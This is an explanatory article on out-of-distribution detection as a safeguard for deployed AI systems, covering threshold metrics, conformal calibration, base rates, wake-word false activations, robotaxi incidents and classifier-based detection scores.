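# Out-of-distribution detection as a safeguard for deployed AI systems, and false positives on near misses

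## Why deployed systems check for unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a family of methods for finding inputs that do not resemble a machine-learning model's training data. Developers measure a model's accuracy on examples of the same kind as its training data, which is a poor guide to its accuracy on other kinds of input. A detector checks each input so that the surrounding system can reject an unfamiliar one, ask a person for help or fall back on something safer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), gives two standard motivations. A diagnostic model without such a check will classify an unknown disease as one of the diseases in its training data. A self-driving car should recognise an unknown situation and hand control to a human.

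### A cat-and-dog classifier shown an aeroplane

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Developers might train a cat-and-dog classifier on thousands of labelled photographs. The training distribution is the statistical source of those photographs. It makes some pictures likely (a cat on a sofa) and others rare (a dog underwater), and it never produces a picture of an aircraft. Inputs from this source are in-distribution, or familiar, and inputs from any other source are out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar.

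Suppose somebody submits a picture of an aeroplane to a classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog". Both answers are wrong, but their probabilities must add up to one, which leaves no way to answer "neither". Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* to explain why the probabilities can be far from the near-even split that would suggest doubt. Training pushes the classifier towards features that separate cats from dogs and gives it no reason to learn any others. If pointed ears count heavily towards "cat" and the aeroplane's tail fin looks pointed enough, the classifier can answer "cat" with high confidence.

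A monitor is a component that checks a model's inputs, internal state or outputs while the model runs, and that can reject a case. For each picture given to an image classifier, the monitor computes a detection score, which is meant to be higher the less familiar the picture is, and rejects the picture if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the classifier labels a picture of an aeroplane "cat". If the aeroplane scores 0.9, the monitor rejects it and the user never sees the label. If it scores 0.4, the monitor accepts it, which makes it a missed anomaly. If a real cat photographed from an odd angle scores 0.75, the monitor raises a false alarm, rejecting a picture that the classifier might have labelled correctly. Lowering the threshold makes the monitor reject more aeroplanes, but also more cats.

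### Changes of appearance and new kinds of thing

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while p(y | x), the probability of each label y given an input x, stays the same. For example, a photograph of a cat taken at night looks unlike one taken at noon, but the correct label is still "cat". *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the case of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work after dark. The causes it lists are often mundane, such as a camera that blurs, more fog than the designers planned for, or a software module that assumes Celsius inside a system that assumes Fahrenheit. Some gaps exist in the training data from the start because certain situations are too dangerous or expensive to record.

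The aeroplane is a semantic shift, meaning that it belongs to a class for which the model has no label. Researchers grade semantic shifts by how far the new class is from the training classes. A fox shown to the cat-and-dog classifier would be near-OOD because it closely resembles cats and dogs, and the aeroplane would be far-OOD.

Rejecting the aeroplane loses no correct answer, because any label the classifier gives it is wrong. But the classifier may well label the night-time cat correctly, and rejecting it would then discard a correct answer. A model that copes with darkness would be the better fix. Li and colleagues remark that much research has gone into detecting shifted inputs rather than into models that generalise to them. Both pictures still count as out-of-distribution, and a test can count flagging either one as a success.

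Statisticians looked for unusual data points for decades before anyone used the term "out-of-distribution (OOD) detection", but the older tasks start with different data. In outlier detection, the analyst already has the whole dataset, outliers included, and looks for points far from the majority, perhaps to clean the data or find fraud. Anomaly detection usually starts from normal examples without class labels and flags departures from them. Under Lu and colleagues' distinction, OOD detection starts from labelled classes and has to deal with inputs that appear only once the model is in use. A hairless cat among the training photographs is an outlier, but it came from the training distribution, so its rarity is not evidence of a shift. An ordinary cat that the classifier calls a dog is a different case, because the classifier has made an error on a familiar input.

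Hodge and colleagues deliberately group outliers, anomalies and novelties under one heading, "generalized OOD", because all of them bear on the safety of an autonomous system. That is reasonable for an engineer who has to list everything that could go wrong, but it means two papers can both report on OOD detection and have measured different things.

### Origins in AI safety research

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, brought the problem into AI safety. It set out five research problems about accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design, and one of these was robustness to distributional change. The paper's running example was an office-cleaning robot. If the robot had learned to clean on factory floors, it might use chemicals that ruin an office, and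 if it had never encountered a pet, it might try to wash one with soap.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) described the already familiar problem of poor performance in new settings as a safety problem because the errors come without warning. Some of its authors had seen this in their own work on speech recognition, where a system trained on clean recordings did very badly on noisy ones and was often highly confident in its mistakes. A medical classifier with the same fault could give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that no human would review the scan.

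Amodei and colleagues consider a model that learns from one distribution, p₀, and then has to work on another, p*, for which its developers have few labels or none. By their definition, the model performs reasonably on p* if it often gets things right there and if the system can tell when it does badly, so that it can act conservatively or ask a person. Some techniques correct for a covariate shift by assuming that p(y | x) has not changed, but nobody can test that assumption without labels for the new inputs, and when it is false the correction fails silently. Amodei and colleagues also pointed out that a safety check that relies on a trained model can fail in the same way as the model it guards.

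*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed a simple first test for unfamiliar inputs. The test takes the probability that a classifier assigns to its top class and treats a low value as a sign that the input is unfamiliar or the answer is wrong. In the paper's experiments, this probability was useful for ranking inputs against each other, although it was unreliable for judging a single input. When a classifier of handwritten digits was given random noise, it named a digit with an average confidence of 91%, but real digits tended to receive even higher confidence. In a random pair of one real digit and one noise image, the real digit had the higher confidence about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

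The first paper on out-of-distribution detection already showed trouble with near misses. The ranking got worse as the unfamiliar inputs came closer to the familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a model to label parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* articles and then gave it tweets and blog posts. The score put the newspaper word ahead of the tweeted word in 80% of pairs, but ahead of the blog word in only 61%, not far above guessing. They attributed the difference to style, since blogs read more like newspaper prose than tweets do.

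*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with a setup that later work kept, in which a model is trained on one public dataset and a second dataset supplies the unfamiliar inputs. This made experiments easy to run, but it also defined "unfamiliar" by where a picture came from, regardless of whether the model would have got it wrong. Li and colleagues still counted Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline among the competitive methods in 2025. The link to safety has also become more detailed, and *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) matches particular causes of shift with particular safety problems.

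### The safety argument in four premises

Engineers who want approval for a safety-critical system usually write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by documents, that the system is acceptably safe under stated conditions. Hodge and colleagues note that developers of learned components often assume that training, testing and operation all draw on the same distribution. This is called the closed-world assumption. A car on a public road can break it on any afternoon, so the safety case needs some way of finding out when that has happened, and the monitor is supposed to provide it. Written out, the argument for the monitor has four premises:

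1. Models fail on unfamiliar inputs, and they fail without signalling it.
2. A score computed while the system runs can show that an input is unfamiliar.
3. The system has a safe response to an alarm.
4. False alarms are rare enough to bear.

The monitor earns its place only if all four hold, and they can fail separately.

The first premise claims both that models can get unfamiliar inputs wrong and that they don't reliably flag their own failures. If a model handles an unfamiliar input correctly, an alarm only interrupts it, and if a model reliably flagged its own failures, it wouldn't need a separate detector. Experiments are needed to measure how often unfamiliar inputs lead to wrong answers, and the evidence is in "Unfamiliar inputs, wrong answers and what happens after an alarm".

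Most of the research concerns the second premise. "Detection scores taken from a trained classifier" and "Density models, outlier examples and ensembles" cover the ways of computing a score. Li and colleagues object to the premise. They argue that the usual scores measure whether a classifier is undecided between its classes, or whether its internal features look unusual, and that these are different questions from where the input came from. "Whether an unusual score means an unfamiliar input" covers that dispute, and "Near misses and why they are hard to reject" covers the inputs that are hardest for any score.

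The third premise is easy to satisfy in a photo app, which can decline to label a picture, but much harder to satisfy when a system must act quickly. Amodei and colleagues suggested asking a human, but added that there may be no time to ask in urgent situations. They described the question of how to respond as mostly unexplored. The evidence on responses is in the same section as the evidence on the first premise.

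The fourth depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, how many familiar ones the monitor rejects by mistake, and who has to deal with the rejections. The calculations are in "False positives, thresholds and rare events", and the sections on wake words and on borderline requests to language models cover products whose users meet the errors directly. Even justified requests for help can overwhelm the people who answer them. This happened to Waymo's driverless taxis during a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday, the requests piled up, and the delayed replies added to the congestion. Waymo blames the scale of the outage, not unfamiliar inputs, but a monitor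 that calls for human help could have the same problem because one cause can set off many alarms at once.

### A robotaxi in heavy smoke

On June 20, 2026, an empty driverless taxi belonging to Zoox, a Californian company, came to a fire hidden by heavy smoke before anyone had put out cones. The car drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote operator then guided it as it backed out. Zoox found no injuries. It recalled the software on all 105 affected vehicles because the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), a filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

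The filing attributes the event to a condition that the software failed to detect, and Zoox called it the only event of its kind that it had experienced. That comes close to the first premise but doesn't prove it. The filing doesn't mention training data, and it describes the repair as an improvement to an existing ability to detect heavy smoke, so the developers had evidently considered smoke before. Emergency scenes are also a known problem across the industry. The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) quotes a letter in which the head of the regulator told companies that it had documented several robotaxis driving into active emergency scenes. A situation that is rare for one fleet can therefore still be foreseeable. From outside the company, it is hard to tell whether the car encountered something missing from its training or mishandled something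 its training had covered.

### The same problem in a wake-word detector

A voice assistant stays idle until someone says its wake word, a short fixed phrase. A small model, the wake-word detector, scores the incoming sound and wakes the assistant when the score passes a threshold. The score is usually high for the wake word and low for everything else, the reverse of an out-of-distribution detection score. A false activation occurs when the assistant wakes although nobody said the phrase.

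The cat-and-dog classifier might run for weeks without receiving a picture of an aeroplane, but most of the sound a wake-word detector picks up is outside its target class. It picks up hours of conversation, television and kitchen noise for every second or so of the wake phrase. Developers can include recordings of other speech in the training data, so ordinary chatter need not be strictly unfamiliar. But they cannot record every surname, song lyric and foreign-language advertisement that will play near the microphone, and the detector has to reject those too.

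A voice assistant should easily reject most sounds that aren't its wake word, such as a running tap, which has almost nothing in common with a spoken phrase. Near misses are harder to reject. A name that differs from the wake word by one vowel, or a longer sentence that happens to contain most of its sounds, scores high because most of the acoustic evidence for the wake word is present. A stricter threshold would keep these out, but it would also reject the owner who mumbles the phrase from the next room with the radio on. The owner's speech is an example of covariate shift, because the label has not changed but the sound differs from the clean examples, which lowers its score. Real wake words and near misses can therefore both score close to the threshold, and the detector can misclassify some of each wherever developers set it.

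A single false activation does much less harm than a misread scan, and Amodei and colleagues counted speech systems among those with relatively limited potential to cause harm. But the detector runs all day in every home that has one, so an error rate that would seem negligible in a diagnostic tool can be enough to activate the device by mistake every evening.

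## False positives, thresholds and rare events

A false positive is an input that a detector wrongly assigns to the class its engineers have named "positive". In wake-word detection, the positive class is the wake phrase, which is the familiar input, so a voice assistant produces a false positive when it wakes to a line of television dialogue. Designers of out-of-distribution monitors usually name the unfamiliar inputs "positive" instead, and a false positive is then a wrongful rejection, such as throwing out an ordinary photograph of a cat.

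A reader who applies the wake-word meaning of "false positive" to a monitor will mistake the number of cats it rejected for the number of aeroplanes it let through. Speech researchers add to the confusion because they often call a false activation a "false alarm", the usual term for a monitor's wrong rejection.

### Two senses of FPR@95

FPR@95, one of the most common metrics in the field, is the false-positive rate at the threshold where the detector recognises 95% of positives. Researchers differ on whether "positive" means an in-distribution or an out-of-distribution input.

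FPR@95 can measure either missed anomalies or false alarms, depending on which class a paper counts as positive. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on photographs that belong to none of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1k, a standard image collection. It counts familiar images as positive, so FPR@95 is the share of foreign images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to keep 95% of familiar ones. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) treats harmful requests to a language model as the unfamiliar class and counts those as positive. Its FPR@95 is therefore the share of safe requests that the filter flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of harmful ones. A low value is good in both papers.

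| Setting | Positive class | What a false positive is |
|---|---|---|
| Wake-word detector | The wake word | Another sound wakes the assistant (false activation) |
| Rozumnyi and colleagues | Familiar images | The detector accepts a foreign image (missed anomaly) |
| Ganguly and colleagues | Harmful requests | The filter flags a safe request (false alarm) |

The two numbers can be far apart for the same detector. Suppose the scores of familiar inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of unfamiliar inputs follow a wider one with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. A threshold of 1.64 keeps 95% of the familiar inputs and lets through 25% of the unfamiliar ones, so FPR@95 is 25% by the image benchmark's definition. To catch 95% of the unfamiliar inputs, the threshold has to drop to −0.29, which rejects 61% of the familiar ones, so FPR@95 is 61% by the request filter's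 definition.

Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, sorted earlier papers by their definition of FPR95 and found that papers citing one another had switched between the two definitions without saying so. They proposed calling the definitions FPR95-ID and FPR95-OOD, after the class that counts as positive. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, noticed the same mismatch and added that some papers don't state which definition they use.

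The confusion has continued despite both warnings. The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) treats familiar inputs as positive. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, adopts OpenOOD's metrics but calls unfamiliar images positive, yet it measures FPR@95 at the threshold where the detector classifies 95% of the familiar data correctly. Taken literally, this would give every detector a false-positive rate of 5%, so the reported figure is presumably the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar. *GOLD* (2025), a paper on detection in graph data, uses both definitions in a single paragraph. It is safest to check which class the 95% refers to before interpreting any FPR@95.

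### Measures that cover every threshold

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how a detector behaves as its threshold changes. When unfamiliar inputs count as positives, the horizontal axis is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags, and the vertical axis is its recall, the share of unfamiliar inputs that it flags. At a very high threshold the detector flags nothing, so the curve starts at the bottom left. As the threshold falls, the curve rises to the top right, where the detector flags everything.

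AUROC is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose three cats score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.75, and two aeroplanes score 0.4 and 0.9. The aeroplane scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one cat and one aeroplane, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The 90% figure for Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier was also an AUROC. Unlike FPR@95, AUROC stays the same when the positive class is swapped, as long as the score changes direction too.

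AUROC leaves out the threshold, which a working monitor needs. The detector with the two bell curves has an AUROC of 0.91, but it must either miss a quarter of the unfamiliar inputs or reject more than 5% of the familiar ones. Detectors with a lower AUROC can be almost useless in practice. In an experiment in the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), one method reached an AUROC of 0.61, better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. At a threshold that kept 95% of the familiar items, it also accepted 91.6% of the unfamiliar ones.

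A detector with one fixed threshold can miss far more of some kinds of unfamiliar input than others. Benchmarks can hide this by picking a new threshold for each set of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody can do for inputs that have yet to arrive. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested a detector called ODIN on a classifier of small photographs in ten classes. With one threshold set to reject 5% of familiar pictures, ODIN missed 4.3% of the pictures in one unfamiliar collection, 11.4% in another and 50.9% in a collection of house numbers. When they instead chose the threshold using a separate collection of unfamiliar photographs, ODIN missed only 17% of the house numbers but rejected 19.6% of the familiar pictures. They recommend tuning the threshold on familiar data, or on unfamiliar data kept out of the final test, and then leaving it unchanged.

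Speech researchers usually draw a detection-error tradeoff (DET) curve, which plots two error rates against each other. These are the false-accept rate, the share of other sounds that the detector mistakes for the wake word, and the false-reject rate, the share of real wake words that it misses. *SELMA* (2025), a paper on a language model for voice assistants, uses DET curves to compare systems and marks the equal error rate on each, where the two rates match. A better detector has a DET curve closer to the bottom left corner, but an ROC curve closer to the top left. The difference matters when a paper reports only an "AUC", or area under the curve. In *LLM-Synth4KWS* (2025), a paper on custom wake words, AUC is the area under the DET curve, so lower is better.

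The equal error rate is a convenient summary, but nobody would ship a wake-word detector set at that point, because one that accepted 3% of other sounds would wake all day long. Developers instead choose a tolerable number of false accepts per hour of audio without the wake word, and compare how many real wake words each detector misses at that level. Hou, Shi and colleagues used one per hour in *Mining Effective Negative Training Samples for Keyword Spotting*. On the phrase "Hi Xiaowen", their strongest baseline with one type of network missed 7.1% of real wake words, and the same network trained by their method missed 3.1%. One false accept an hour would still come to 24 a day if a household's audio resembled the test audio.

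### Setting a threshold from familiar data

Developers rarely have a representative sample of the unfamiliar inputs a system will encounter, but they have plenty of familiar ones. They usually set some of these aside, score them, and place the threshold at a high quantile of the scores. With the threshold at the 99th percentile, the monitor should reject about 1% of familiar inputs.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, used this recipe for monitors that read a chatbot's conversations. They set the threshold so that a monitor flagged 1% of 2,160 safe conversations of a familiar kind, or about 22 of them. They then measured recall on seven kinds of misbehaviour left out of the training data, and their best combination caught 45.7% on average. The recipe controls only false alarms, and recall at that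 threshold depends on the score.

A conformal p-value turns the recipe into a guarantee. The developer scores n familiar inputs that played no part in training the detector, called the calibration set. For a new input, let k be the number of calibration scores at least as high as its own. Then

p = (k + 1) / (n + 1).

If four of 999 calibration inputs score at least as high as the new input, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The monitor rejects the input if p is at most a chosen level α, such as 0.01. The probability of rejecting a familiar input is then at most α.

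Araz and Spannowsky (2026) give a short proof in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*. If the new input is of the same kind as the calibration inputs and there are no ties, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when ranked with the n calibration scores from highest to lowest. The monitor rejects the input only if its score is among the first α(n + 1) places, so the chance of rejection is at most α. Ties can only make the p-value larger, so the bound still holds when they occur.

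The argument assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the detector. A detector that gave every input a random score would satisfy the guarantee while catching about 1% of the anomalies. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) separate the validity of the p-values from the detector's power to find anomalies in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*. They also point out that a small calibration set limits how small a p-value can get. With 50 calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02, so a monitor with α at 0.01 would never raise an alarm.

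The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues object in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) that a company has only one set and may be unlucky with it. For a target rate α and n calibration inputs, the true false-alarm rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol checked this known formula on 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 house-number images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024). With α = 1% and 999 calibration inputs, 95% of developers would get a true rate between about 0.5% and 1.7%. With 9,999 inputs, the range narrows to roughly 0.8% to 1.2%. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values whose guarantee holds for a chosen proportion of developers,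 such as 90%, but these catch fewer anomalies.

### When ordinary traffic changes

The proof depends on exchangeability, and more calibration data cannot help when that assumption fails. Inputs are exchangeable if their order carries no information, so that the new input could just as well have been any of the calibration inputs. Suppose the developers of the cat-and-dog classifier calibrate its monitor on summer photographs. In December users send darker pictures, which tend to score higher than the summer ones. A December cat is then more likely than a summer cat to rank near the top, so the monitor rejects more than 1% of cats, and the developers cannot detect the change from the p-value itself.

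Araz and Spannowsky measured such a failure in simulated particle-collider data. They calibrated on events from one mass range and tested on events from another. The p-values of ordinary background events came out too small, so the false-alarm rate exceeded its nominal level. Physicists search for new particles by counting unusual events, and the extra false alarms looked like a signal about 46 standard deviations strong, although they all came from background events.

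A change of language can also cause false positives in a chatbot's monitor. Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, which the monitors' training data did not cover. One monitor combined a safety classifier with a measure of how far a conversation's internal representation lay from those in the training data. With its threshold still set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, it flagged 98.4% of the Swahili ones. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's training data reduced this to 7.6% without lowering average recall. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can easily remove such false alarms. That is fair once somebody has noticed the problem and confirmed that the conversations are harmless, but the monitor will flag nearly all harmless Swahili conversations until then.

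Statisticians can partly correct for a gradual shift by giving more weight to the calibration inputs that most resemble current traffic. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) reports that as these weights become more uneven, the standard method can no longer produce small p-values, and a randomised version that avoids this problem gives inconsistent results.

Developers can also check the p-values of recent traffic, which should spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the traffic is familiar and the assumption holds. A pile-up near 0 is a warning. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs a drastic change in the data that leaves the p-values uniform, so neither an even spread nor a steady alarm rate proves that the traffic is unchanged.

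### One anomaly in 10,000 inputs

Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, most alarms can be false if the base rate of anomalies, meaning how common they are, is low. Suppose one input in 10,000 is anomalous, and a monitor catches 45% of anomalies and flags 1% of normal inputs. In a million inputs, it would catch 45 of the 100 anomalies and flag 9,999 of the 999,900 normal inputs. Of the 10,044 alarms, about 0.45%, or one in 223, would be real.

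In general, if π is the proportion of anomalies, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

This share is the monitor's precision, which better recall hardly improves when π is small. Even a monitor that caught all 100 anomalies would have a precision of only 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.1%, would raise precision to 4.3% if recall stayed the same, although a stricter threshold usually lowers recall. For half the alarms to be real at 45% recall, the monitor could flag only about one normal input in 22,000. But if one input in 100 were anomalous, the original monitor would have a precision of 31%.

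*What Information Matters?* (2026), another paper on graph data, warns that AUROC can look too optimistic when anomalies are rare, because it doesn't change with their proportion. The paper also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on that proportion. The test set therefore needs roughly the same proportion of anomalies as real traffic for this figure to describe a deployed system. A test set with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs would make the monitor look far better than it would be in use.

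A monitor with a precision of 0.45% can still be useful. An input that sets it off is about 45 times as likely to be anomalous as one picked at random, so it is reasonable to run a second, more resource-intensive check on flagged inputs. Sending every alarm straight to a person is less practical, because at two minutes an alarm, reviewers would spend about 335 hours on each million inputs to find 45 anomalies. If the monitor rejects inputs automatically, 1% of normal users lose the service, and how much this harms them depends on the fallback.

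The calculation also holds only if all the normal inputs are familiar. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's traffic is harmless conversation in Swahili, and the monitor flags 98.4% of it, as in Feng and colleagues' test. Those 10,000 conversations in every million would produce 9,840 alarms, about as many as all the other harmless conversations together.

Hennhöfer and colleagues recommend controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, when a system screens many inputs. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts a batch of m p-values from smallest to largest. It finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than kq/m, where q is the tolerated share of false alarms, and flags the first k inputs. In Hennhöfer and colleagues' demonstration on a public dataset, with q set to 20%, the detector caught 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its alarms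 were false.

This approach needs a lot of calibration data when anomalies are rare. To flag 50 inputs out of a million with q at 10%, the fiftieth-smallest p-value must be no more than 5 in a million. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the developer needs at least 199,999 calibration inputs, all still representative of current traffic. The score must also rank real anomalies above nearly all of those inputs. If it doesn't, the procedure still keeps the false discovery rate within q, but it flags very few inputs.

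### Ten decisions a second

The base rate is even more extreme for a wake-word detector because it makes so many decisions. *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (2026) tests a detector that scores a 1.5-second window of audio, moving the window forward a tenth of a second each time. It therefore makes ten decisions a second, or 864,000 a day. If every wrong decision woke the assistant separately, a limit of one false activation a day would allow only one error in 864,000 decisions. An error rate of 1%, which would be respectable in many classification tasks, would produce 8,640 wrong decisions a day.

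Those decisions are not independent, because each window shares 1.4 seconds of audio with the next. A phrase that resembles the wake word will usually push several windows in a row over the threshold, which the user experiences as one activation. The test in *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* therefore merges neighbouring detections into one event. A new event can begin only after the score has dropped below the threshold and at least a second has passed since the last detection. If a typical false activation covers five windows, one false activation a day corresponds to an error rate of 5.8 in a million per decision, five times the limit from the simple calculation.

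False accepts per hour avoids this dependence on the window. A developer who doubled the number of decisions per second could halve the error rate per decision without reducing the number of interruptions, but the hourly figure would stay the same. The hourly figure does depend on the rule for merging detections, and even more on what the audio contains, since an hour of talk radio is a very different test from an hour of silence. A count of false accepts can't be converted to an hourly rate without the length of the recording. The streaming wake-word target in MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* allows at most eight false positives and eight false negatives, which is a clear pass mark for a fixed recording but doesn't predict the error rate at home.

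### How long a clean test has to run

Suppose a developer plays T hours of audio without the wake word and the voice assistant never wakes. The true rate of false activations could still be above zero. If they occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). This falls to 5% when λT is about 3, so a test with no false activations gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/T. To show that the rate is below 0.1 an hour, the developer needs 30 hours without a false activation. Showing that it is below one a day takes 72 hours, and showing that it is below one a week takes three weeks.

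A single false activation in the test raises the bound to about 4.7/T, so the developer would need 47 hours of testing to support the same claim of 0.1 false activations an hour. Eight false activations raise the bound to about 14.4/T.

Short recordings support much weaker claims about false positive rates than the thresholds chosen on them suggest. *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* sets its threshold to allow at most 0.5 false activations an hour on a validation stream of 5,000 back-to-back utterances that don't contain the wake word. If each utterance lasts about a second, as recordings of single words often do, the stream runs for 1.4 hours. The limit then permits no false activations at all, and a run without any is still compatible with a true rate as high as about two an hour. The paper applies the threshold to a separate test stream, which removes the bias of choosing and judging it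 on the same audio, but the length of that stream still limits how low a rate the result can establish.

The formula is also valid only if the test audio resembles the audio in use and false activations don't come in clusters. One advertisement that sounds like the wake word can wake the same device every evening for a month. Repeating a ten-hour recording three times doesn't provide thirty hours of evidence, because a detector that rejects a sound once will very likely reject it again. Even thirty different hours from a quiet office would be poor evidence about a living room with the television on.

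## Detection scores taken from a trained classifier

A post-hoc detection score uses numbers that a trained classifier already produces, so developers can add it without retraining the model, which Lu and colleagues note is slow and expensive. It also suits people who have downloaded a model and can't retrain it.

An image classifier reaches its answer in three steps. Its layers first turn the picture x into a feature vector h, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that each measure how strongly the picture shows some learned pattern. The last layer then computes one number per class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of the features:

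z_c = w_c · h + b_c.

Finally, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_c = e^(z_c) / Σ_j e^(z_j).

Some detection scores use only the logits or the probabilities. Others compare the feature vector with those of the training pictures.

### Softmax, maximum logit and energy

Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest of the p_c. It assumes that the classifier won't give any class a high probability when the input is unfamiliar. A high MSP therefore indicates a familiar input, so a monitor uses the negative MSP as its score, which is higher for unfamiliar inputs. *Igeood* (2022) points out that trained networks usually put nearly all the probability on one class, which makes it hard to tell inputs apart by their MSP.

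Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, because it depends only on the differences between them. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives picture A the logits (10, 8, 7) and picture B the logits (4, 1, 0). The MSP is 0.84 for A and 0.94 for B, so B looks more familiar. The maximum logit, another score that is higher for familiar inputs, is 10 for A and 4 for B, so by that score A looks more familiar.

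Liu, Wang and colleagues proposed a score that also keeps the overall level of the logits in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020). The energy of an input is

E(x) = −log Σ_c e^(z_c).

Energy is higher for less familiar inputs, so a monitor can use it directly. The energies of A and B are −10.2 and −4.1, so A again looks more familiar. The scores are closely related, since the logarithm of the MSP equals the maximum logit plus the energy. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a familiar picture had an MSP of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number had an MSP of 0.99. Their energies were much further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11.

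Energy is the better guide only if the overall level of the logits reflects how familiar the input is. Liu and colleagues argue that it does, and *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) cites a link between energy and likelihood as theoretical support. If e^(−E(x)) were proportional to the probability of picture x under the training distribution, energy would rank inputs exactly by likelihood. Ordinary training does not enforce this proportionality. The usual loss for a picture of class y is −log p_y, which stays the same if all the logits for that picture rise by the same amount. Energy therefore relies on a side effect of training that a different training recipe could weaken.

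Energy and the maximum logit can also disagree when there are many classes. The log-sum-exp, which is the energy with its sign reversed, exceeds the maximum logit by at most log C, where C is the number of classes. This bound is 1.1 for three classes and 6.9 for 1,000. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives a familiar picture one logit of 8 and 999 logits of 0, and gives an unfamiliar picture a logit of 1.5 for every class. The log-sum-exp is 8.3 for the familiar picture and 8.4 for the unfamiliar one, so energy wrongly ranks the unfamiliar picture as more familiar. The maximum logit and the MSP both rank the two pictures correctly.

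### ODIN's temperature and input perturbation

ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant published in 2018, modifies the MSP in two ways. First, it divides every logit by a temperature T before applying softmax, which makes the probabilities less extreme. With T = 10, the maximum probability falls from 0.84 to 0.39 for picture A and from 0.94 to 0.41 for picture B. B still scores as more familiar than A, because dividing the logits does not restore their overall level. At very high temperatures, the score ranks inputs by the gap between the top logit and the average logit, which is 1.7 for A and 2.3 for B.

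The second change is to alter the picture slightly before scoring it. ODIN moves every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the top probability:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log max_c p_c(x; T)).

The method then computes the maximum probability for the altered picture x̃ at the same temperature. It assumes that a small change raises this probability more for familiar pictures than for unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between them. Finding the direction of the change requires a backward pass through the network, and scoring the altered picture requires a second forward pass. Developers also have to choose T and ε. *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) notes that the original work chose both using samples of unfamiliar data, which developers may not have.

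### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis score measures how far a feature vector lies from the nearest class, taking into account how much the features normally vary. Developers run the labelled training pictures through the network and compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes. The squared distance to class c is

d_c² = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c),

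and the score is the smallest d_c². It assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud and that all the clouds have the same size and shape.

If a class is centred on (0, 0) and has two independent features with variances of 4 and 0.25, the point (3, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 9/4, or 2.25, and the point (0, 2) has one of 4/0.25, or 16. The second point is closer to the centre in Euclidean distance, but it is four standard deviations away along a feature that varies little, while the first is only one and a half standard deviations away.

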